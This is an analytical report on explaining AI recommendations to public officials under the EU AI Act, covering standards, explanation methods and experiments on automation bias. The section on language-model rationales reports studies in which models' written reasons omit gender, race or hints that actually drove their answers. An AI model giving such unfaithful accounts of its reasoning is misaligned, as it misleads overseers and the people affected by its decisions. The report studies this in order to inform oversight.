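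The Act requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly. On the text alone, it probably leaves the method to the provider. If a reliability figure and a clear description are enough, the provider need not give reasons for each case. *Meaningful XAI* comes close to this view when it predicts that providers assessing their risks will often find some local explanation necessary for effective oversight.

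How much this requires would then depend on the model. The Dutch model was a simple scorecard, so the tax authority could easily have listed the indicators behind each score. It would struggle to argue that no interpretation method was "available". A provider whose system is built on a large language model could make that argument more credibly.

Enforcement may focus on documentation whichever reading is right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that an auditor can verify documentation with a checklist, whereas traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective. An inspector with limited time will therefore tend to check the instructions for use first.

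### The draft European standards

Technical standards could settle part of this dispute in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on transparency and human oversight, among other subjects. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If the standard did not require local explanations, a provider whose system followed it would be fairly safe in leaving them out.

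The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for the standards committee, reported in February 2026 that the relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May the committee had split the draft into three parts. Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, while part 2 covers transparency and part 3 covers human oversight.

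None of the three is finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed all three as under development in July. DIN, the German standards body, published part 3 in August and accepted comments until 7 October. In November, VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, still described part 2 as a draft.

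Part 3 is the most useful of them for officials. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on helping "designated persons" to interpret outputs, on training material for them, and on how they disregard, override or reverse an output. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, while Article 14 requires only that overseers remain aware of it. Part 1 adds less, but its clause on which events a system should log so that the deployer can monitor it could give an office the pooled results its caseworkers lack.

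Public comments may come too late to change the first versions. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that a draft approved at the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. According to ETUC, the draft on quality management failed at the enquiry stage in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité listed it as published by July.

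### What public registers add

Governments also publish information about their algorithms for the public. Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems from Annex III in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them. The public can read most entries, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets the format for records like the one on the barring service's summaries. The Dutch government's algorithm register contains descriptions of algorithms from ministries, municipalities and other public bodies.

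A journalist or a claimant can use these registers to find out that a system exists, who runs it and what it is for, but the registers contain nothing about individual files. If the Dutch register had listed the childcare model in 2015, a parent could have learned that software selected applications for checking, but the entry would not have shown the parent or the caseworker what had raised that parent's score.

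The EU database may help officials indirectly. The provider's entry for a benefits system must include the instructions for use, so a caseworker whose employer never circulated them could look them up.

### An instruction sheet for the benefits office

A compliant sheet for the caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office could contain the following. All the details, including the figures for self-employed claimants, are invented.

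- **Purpose.** The model selects claims for a manual check. Do not use a flag as evidence that a claimant is not entitled to the benefit or has committed fraud.
- **Meaning of a flag.** The claim resembles past claims in which staff found an irregularity. Most of those irregularities were honest mistakes.
- **Reliability.** In a test on 10,000 claims, the model flagged 600, of which 180 were irregular. It missed another 120 irregular claims, so a claim without a flag may still contain an error.
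- **Groups.** Among self-employed claimants, 40 of 200 flags were right (20%). Among everyone else, 140 of 400 were right (35%).
- **Limits.** The share of correct flags will fall if irregularities become rarer. The test predates this year's change to the income rules, so the figures may no longer hold.
- **Data.** The model uses address history, household size, declared income and earlier corrections, as recorded on the first of the month. It does not read letters or notes.
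- **Reasons.** The system does not show why it flagged a particular claim.
- **Oversight.** You may dismiss a flag after checking the file. Each month your team leader receives the share of flags that turned out to be right.

This sheet would improve on the words "high risk" on a screen. A caseworker reviewing a self-employed claimant's file would know that about four in five high-risk flags on such claimants are wrong. The line on data would also prompt the caseworker to look for a letter explaining a drop in income, since the model could not have read it.

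The two readings of the Act lead to different conclusions about the line on reasons. If good documentation is enough, the provider has honestly described a system without an explanation feature, but if the Act requires reasons for each case, the provider has admitted a breach.

Either way, the caseworker still doesn't know why this claim was among the 600, or how high it ranked. The claimant may be self-employed and have recently moved, and the sheet has no figure for that combination. Or the model may have counted an earlier correction that the office has since reversed on appeal. The caseworker can find the reversal in the file, but can't tell whether the claim would still be flagged without the correction.

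## Ways to explain a recommendation, and how far they can be trusted

A caseworker who suspects that an overturned correction caused a flag needs an explanation of that one output. Developers can explain it in several ways, and each method provides different information.

| Explanation | Question it answers for the official |
|---|---|
| Points table | How does the model turn any file into a score? |
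| Feature attribution | How much did each entry in this file add to the score? |
| Counterfactual | Which entries would have to be different for the flag to disappear? |
| Calibrated confidence | How often do claims with this score turn out to be irregular? |
| Written rationale | What reason does a language model give for its output? |

### A model simple enough to read

In another invented example, the benefits office switches to a very small model. Every claim starts at a risk of 3%, and four lines determine what raises it.

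| Entry in the file | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Late filing | 2 |
| Change of address | 2 |
| Declared income does not match tax records | 10 |
| Change of address and income mismatch together | a further 10 |

The office flags claims that score 20% or more. One claimant filed late, changed address and has an income mismatch, so the score is 3 + 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 27%, and the office flags the claim. The caseworker can check the sum by hand and can see that the model uses no other information, such as nationality.

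Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. It can also match the original's outputs while relying on different inputs. For example, journalists at ProPublica built a model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores could instead depend on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race.

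Rudin rejects the common objection that simple models are less accurate when the data is made up of meaningful entries, such as dates and amounts. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

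Rudin also prints a five-line points table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets two points, which the table converts to a risk of 73.1%. An algorithm chose the lines and the points, though the table looks as if a person had made it by hand. Rudin suspects that such models exist in many fields because most datasets allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and some are likely to be simple. That is a good reason to look for a simple model, but the search may not find one.

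Software for building these tables has improved since. *SHAPoint* (2025) describes FasterRisk, which produces a pool of near-optimal small models with whole-number points, and proposes a method that derives the points from a more complex model. A table made that way is a faithful explanation only if the office uses the table itself to score claims. If the office still scores them with the complex model, the table is another approximation of that model.

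### Dividing the score among the entries

Many authorities will have a model too large to print. They can instead use feature attribution, which divides one score among the entries in the file. It is hard to decide how to assign points that two entries produce together, such as the extra 10 for an address change combined with an income mismatch.

The most common method is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory. The calculation starts from the base score, adds the entries one at a time and records how much each raises the score. It repeats this for every possible order (six orders for three entries) and takes the average for each entry.

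| Order of adding | Late filing | Address change | Income mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, address, mismatch | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Late, mismatch, address | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Address, late, mismatch | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Address, mismatch, late | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Mismatch, late, address | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Mismatch, address, late | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2** | **7** | **15** |

The extra 10 points go to whichever of the two linked entries comes later. Each comes later in half the orders, so each ends up with 5 of those points on top of what it adds alone. The three values add up to 24 points, the difference between 3% and 27%.

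SHAP, a popular software package, draws these values as bars that move the score up or down from a starting point. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, used such a chart for a loan applicant whose features raised the "bad credit" score from an average of 0.3 to 0.68. Twenty entries can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software often has to estimate the values from a sample.

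Every attribution also depends on what an entry's absence means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no method is free of such assumptions. In the table above, absence means that the claimant did not move. If the software instead compares this claimant with someone who also moved but filed on time and has no mismatch, the starting point is 5%, the late filing gets 2, the mismatch gets 20 and the address change gets nothing. Both sets of values are correct, but a caseworker who sees only "address change: 0" could easily conclude that the address doesn't matter.

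Entries that tend to occur together cause more trouble. For example, people who move may tend to file late. The software can fill in a missing filing date from claims in general, or from claims that resemble the rest of the file. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the entries are statistically independent. With the second approach, an entry the model never uses can still get credit because it helps predict one the model does use.

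### What would make the flag disappear

To find out what the score would be without the address change, someone has to calculate it again. A caseworker who instead subtracts the address change's 7 points from 27 gets 20%, which would leave the claim flagged. That figure is wrong because the attribution splits the extra 10 points between two entries, but removing either entry removes all 10.

| Version of the file | Score | Flagged? |
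|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 27% | Yes |
| Without the late filing | 25% | Yes |
| Without the address change | 15% | No |
| Without the income mismatch | 7% | No |

A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if the input were different. Suppose the claimant never moved, and a clerk entered another household's new address in the claimant's file. With the address corrected, the score is 15%, so the office would not have flagged the claim. The wrong entry and the evidence against it now give the caseworker grounds to dispute the flag, which an error in the filing date would not have done.

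Disputing the flag doesn't clear the claimant, because the income mismatch is still unexplained and a 15% risk is five times the starting risk. The caseworker may still decide to ask about the income, but for those reasons rather than because the system flagged the file.

The same test would show whether the overturned correction matters. It requires only the scoring software and permission to run it on an edited copy of the file, so a supplier could offer the test without revealing its weights.

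Counterfactual software usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the output. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ between people, depending on circumstances that are not in the database. It is also an unreliable guide for an official checking a file for errors, because the entry that needs the smallest change may well be correct. Testing the entries most likely to be wrong would be more useful.

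A counterfactual can also mislead when several facts each justify the outcome on their own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact alone rules the family out. A small language model gave the assets as the reason for the refusal, which was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit would still be refused because of the home. The flagged claim is different because the flag needs both linked entries, so correcting either one is enough.

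Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and federal student aid. The study covered refusals with several independent reasons. An explanation counted as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. Of 17,859 explanations that fully named a true reason, 37% failed this test. The most capable commercial models passed it in 92 to 99% of these refusals, and weaker models did better when asked for every rule that applied. The test is lenient, since an explanation can pass without saying which change would work.

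### Whether 27% means 27%

The attributions and counterfactuals for the flagged claim would describe the model just as accurately even if its scores were badly wrong. The caseworker can learn something about the claim from the 27% only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 27 of every 100 claims that score 27% should turn out to be irregular. *CredWise* (2026), a paper on credit risk, notes that good ranking does not guarantee calibration.

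A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting an irregular claim as 1 and a regular one as 0. Lower scores are better. If 27 of 100 similar claims are irregular, a model that gives each claim a risk of 27% scores 0.197, while one that gives each 60% scores 0.306. The inflated 60% figure would lead a caseworker to believe that each of these claims is probably irregular.

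An office that investigates only flagged claims can't check its model's calibration below the flagging threshold, so it also has to investigate a random sample of the other claims. Calibration can be no more accurate than the record of which claims were irregular, and in the Netherlands that record reflected over-strict decisions.

### When explanation methods disagree

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of a file, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The two methods often give different reasons for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often come across such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one treating a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and the other as a reason against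 it.

Krishna and colleagues then trained a neural network on COMPAS data with seven features and explained its predictions with six methods. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other for some defendants. The researchers also asked specialists, who would have more basis for choosing than a caseworker, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the specialists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

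Later work has found the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Even a routine choice in preparing the data can change the reasons given. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping a single feature, age, into bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but 45 to 94% had a large change in their SHAP attributions without any change in the prediction.

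Explanations can differ and still be faithful. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. The attribution method gave identical results each time it ran on the same model, so the differences arose because the models had reached the same prediction in different ways. An authority that replaces its fraud model could therefore flag the same claimant as before, but for different reasons.

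*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between several explanation methods as evidence that the explanation is not a quirk of one method, but not as proof that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal.

Tests of which method is most faithful also disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone who chooses a test must justify it by what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its case study is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for selecting the reasons American lenders give when they notify applicants of a refusal.

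For an official looking for errors in a file, recalculated counterfactuals are probably the safest choice, because anyone can check one by rerunning the model. The choice among Shapley methods may matter less. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight variants in a fraud-detection setting, and none improved the analysts' performance, although the explanations made them more confident.

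### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can assess a file and write out its reasons in plain sentences. An official can read them without knowing statistics, and they often sound like a colleague's. But the stated reasons may not match what drove the answer. Researchers test this by changing one fact in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

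In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues illustrate the problem using GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They asked it 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

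More capable models did the same in a more realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen résumés, with details about a real company or an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

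Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models exam questions with misleading hints and studied the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
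| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

An official who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. It was also high, at 72.2%, when the hint was an earlier answer that the model could stay consistent with. A benefits file contains many earlier decisions, which might influence a model in a similar way. Young searched for keywords, so the method would have missed acknowledgments that used other words.

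There is also evidence in favour of these rationales. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

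Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved and killed the men. If the same rate applied to the benefits office's 600 flags, 30 to 90 rationales would be highly misleading, and readers could not identify them from their wording.

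These findings are easier to reconcile if faithfulness depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer right. Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening is different because a model can easily produce a plausible justification afterwards. By that logic, an official has more reason to trust written reasoning when the model is adding up a year of irregular income than when it is judging whether a claimant's story is credible. Of these two tasks, the official can check only the income calculation.

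Another design uses the language model only to explain the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a system for matching patients to clinical trials. A solver, a program that applies formal rules, derives whether the patient is eligible and which conditions would reverse the result. A language model then puts this into words. The wording can still be wrong, but a clinician can compare it with the recorded derivation. This design could suit entitlement rules, which legislators have already written down. It would not work for predicting fraud, because there is no rule to derive the answer from.

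### Faithful explanations of bad scores

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile that was about as easy to understand as a model can be. It used three criteria to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. According to DataGuidance, students scored higher if they were young, took a vocational course or had an address close to their parents' home.

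The Dutch data protection authority found that these criteria rested on "experience and common sense", without objective justification. In an answer to parliament, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen (the Dutch official publications), the government conceded that DUO's own research had found too weak a statistical link between type of education and misuse of the grant. The profile did not use students' backgrounds, but students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, so DUO checked them more often. The education minister apologised for this indirect discrimination (NL Times, *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background*, 2024).

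A faithful explanation of one student's score might have been "vocational course, lives two kilometres from parents, aged 18". This would have fully explained the score without giving any evidence that the student was cheating. It could still have prompted an official to object, as seeing the citizenship indicator might have done in the benefits scandal, but the official would have needed outcome data to show that the criteria didn't predict cheating.

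Amsterdam's Smart Check model selected welfare applications for investigation using an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate, readable contribution from each feature. The city promised in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Overheid.nl, that caseworkers could see which data had led to a flag. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) recounts that the city revised the model after tests revealed bias, then found in a live pilot that some biases remained, including one against women, and scrapped it. A caseworker could have read a faithful explanation of every flag without noticing the bias, since this kind of bias appears only when someone compares flags across many applicants.

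An explanation of the score also leaves out what the authority does with it. In Amsterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports, investigators could respond to a flag by demanding bank statements, summoning the applicant or visiting their home. A list of features can't explain why a given score should justify a home visit. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a fraud model in a large Dutch city, criticises research on explainable AI for rarely covering the institutions around a model.

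A Dutch state commission has since advised the government to stop profiling people with data and to check everyone or a random sample instead. The commission argues that random checks are "easier to explain" and reduce the risk of discrimination (Erasmus Magazine, *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*). In the hypothetical benefits office, random checks would find about a tenth as many irregular claims as checking the same number of flagged claims. Despite this advice, DUO is working on a new detection system.

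## Over-reliance, and whether explanations reduce it

People who want AI recommendations explained to officials often assume that officials will then spot the wrong ones. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust a machine's advice to begin with, which can be too much or too little.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission by following a recommendation despite contrary evidence, such as cutting a benefit because the system flagged a discrepancy that a letter in the file explains. An official makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as approving an irregular claim. According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure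 may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. A caseworker with a backlog and no public profile is therefore probably more prone to over-reliance than an elected judge.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. It can develop after people see an algorithm make mistakes.

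Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and ignoring it otherwise. For example, a caseworker who suspects self-employed people of hiding income might accept every flag on them and dismiss the flags on everyone else. This caseworker rejects many flags, so a manager could easily mistake the pattern for independent judgment.

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes appropriate reliance as neither stubborn rejection nor complacent acceptance. Appropriate reliance is hard to measure. Suppose four caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office each check 100 flagged claims, 30 of which are irregular.

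| Caseworker | Irregular claims corrected (of 30) | Regular claims wrongly cut (of 70) | Agreed with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 27 | 3 | 30% |
| Over-reliant | 29 | 41 | 70% |
| Dismissive | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Arbitrary | 9 | 21 | 30% |

A caseworker who reviews the system's flags carefully and one who decides arbitrarily can agree with the system equally often. Telling them apart requires knowing which flags were right. Many experiments measure only how much people trusted the advice or how often they followed it, so they provide limited evidence about how well people spot errors.

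### The duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and they found no explanation for the choice in its drafting history.

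The wording puts the duty on the provider, which designs the screen and writes the instructions but controls only some of the causes. The authority sets caseworkers' workload, which affects how tired they get, and decides what training they receive and whether they have to account for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers also have a duty to enable awareness. They derive it from Article 26(2), which requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. The Act doesn't state this duty outright, but the argument is sensible because the provider can't change caseworkers' working conditions.

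Laux and Ruschemeier think a provider must do more to meet the duty than explain in one paragraph of the manual that automation bias exists. They reason that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement would mean little if nobody checked whether the warning worked. They want providers to take measures that make the bias less likely. This goes beyond the literal text, since making people aware of the bias is not the same as reducing it. A caseworker who knows all about automation bias may still have no time to open the file, and a lighter workload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

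Warnings could also lead officials to reject good advice, especially if a provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) attached them to every output. The provider would not suffer the consequences of those errors. In a benefits office they would mostly be missed overpayments, but in child protection a social worker might dismiss a correct alert about a child in danger. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may implicitly accept some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. They would prefer technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI and to cover all relevant biases. The clause on testing for automation bias in the draft European standard on human oversight would be a first step.

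Enforcement will be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The caseworker may have read the file carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion as the system. Re-running an office's decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. These experts could examine the warnings overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. An expert could cite, for example, a log showing that somebody approved 40 benefit cuts in 20 minutes.

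The expert also needs a standard for what the overseer should have noticed. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the provider of a recruitment tool promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the provider's measure, but an overseer applying EU discrimination law would have to look at the context and might reasonably accept the result. It would then be hard to show that the overseer had deferred to the tool.

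The duty doesn't cover tools that a provider has exempted as minor under Article 6(3), such as software that compares finished decisions with earlier patterns. A person reviewing the software's findings could over-rely on it as easily as on a high-risk system. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption.

### Whether people defer to the machine

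Green and Chen tested reliance on risk scores in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict how American defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants did not have to be judges, and they made their predictions without a defendant present. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, so they were not simply copying it. They also could not judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were. Seeing the score led them to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white defendants.

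Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with evidence that contradicted it. In all three experiments, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms, but they may rely too much on both sources. If a caseworker trusts a wrong prediction and a claimant loses a benefit, the harm to the claimant is the same whichever source it came from.

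The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence. People followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can reduce selective adherence, but a line in an instruction manual is a much weaker reminder than a scandal that brought down a government. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between the groups.

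*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied police officers using a task from their own work. About 400 Dutch officers received an online survey describing a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each incident, officers chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would normally choose. After the robbery, for example, they would wait near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The final sample was 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios.

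The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommended place | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Conflicts with it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the recommendation significantly more when it fitted their usual judgment. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and "only trust" advice that confirms their own view. This is too strong, because average trust in the conflicting recommendations was also above the midpoint of the scale, and at most about half a point lower than trust in the confirming ones.

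The gap may not be a bias. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the better of two places 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They are then right about 84% of the time when they agree, but the system is right only half the time when they disagree. An officer who trusts the system more when it agrees with them is therefore reasoning well. That trust becomes a problem if the two share the same mistakes, for instance because the system learned from the decisions of similar officers. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence that they are right, as with the Dutch benefits model, which learned from staff's earlier corrections, some of which were too strict.

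### Professionals who saw that the AI discriminated

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Recruiters earned money if the applicant they hired had solved many sums, and lenders earned money if the applicant they chose had repaid a lot.

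*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper, describes an experiment in which one group decided alone. A second group had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, based on the explanation method LIME. In an example from the generic AI, "male" has two plus signs and "female" two minus signs, which makes it very clear that the recommendation rests on gender.

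The professionals followed the generic AI just as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI biased their choices against women and Italians, even though the grades were visible.

But the professionals relied little on either system. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With so little reliance, the experiment could hardly have detected a large difference between the two systems. It also can't isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who had an AI saw the grades.

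Participants mostly paid for ignoring the advice.

| Average result | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders: repaid by the applicant they chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Lenders: repaid by the applicant the AI recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Recruiters: sums solved by the applicant they chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Recruiters: sums solved by the applicant the AI recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

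Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their results. They still rated their confidence in their choices at 3.3 out of 4 on average. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion. However, the advantage of following the AI may be overstated, because the applicants came from the group whose data trained the models, and the researchers did not test the models on separate data.

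The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This may explain why the grades had so little effect. Knowing that a system penalises women is of little use to a recruiter who earns more by picking the best performer and has not been told to disregard the penalty. A Dutch caseworker who had seen the citizenship indicator might have reacted the same way.

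### What explanations changed

Selten and colleagues' police experiment did isolate the effect of an explanation, because officers were randomly assigned to receive the same recommendation with or without one. After the robbery, for instance, the explanation for recommending the place near the highway was that robbers often flee that way. Explanations did not significantly change the officers' trust. The largest difference was for conflicting recommendations, where average trust was a quarter of a point higher with an explanation, and a bigger sample might have confirmed a small effect.

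Such an effect would not necessarily be good. No suspects were really fleeing, so the experiment had no correct answer, and more trust in a conflicting recommendation could mean that an officer had learned something or that a plausible explanation had led them to abandon sound judgment. Trust did have some effect on behaviour. Each extra point of trust was associated with about a quarter higher odds of following the recommendation.

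*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, pictures and a combination of the two as explanations of a predictive policing system, in an experiment with retired police officers and laypeople. The combination raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no form of explanation brought participants' trust to the level the system warranted. Similarly, the fraud analysts who worked with eight kinds of Shapley explanation became more confident but did not perform better.

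*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. In their experiments, explanations of any kind made citizens trust the police's recommendations more. They suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining rather than to the content. Officials are in a different position from citizens using a police service, but if they react the same way, an explanation will raise their trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

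In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether or not the answer was correct. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is a reason for summary tools to cite their sources, as the British barring service's tool does, though citations don't show what a summary leaves out.

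### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

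| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

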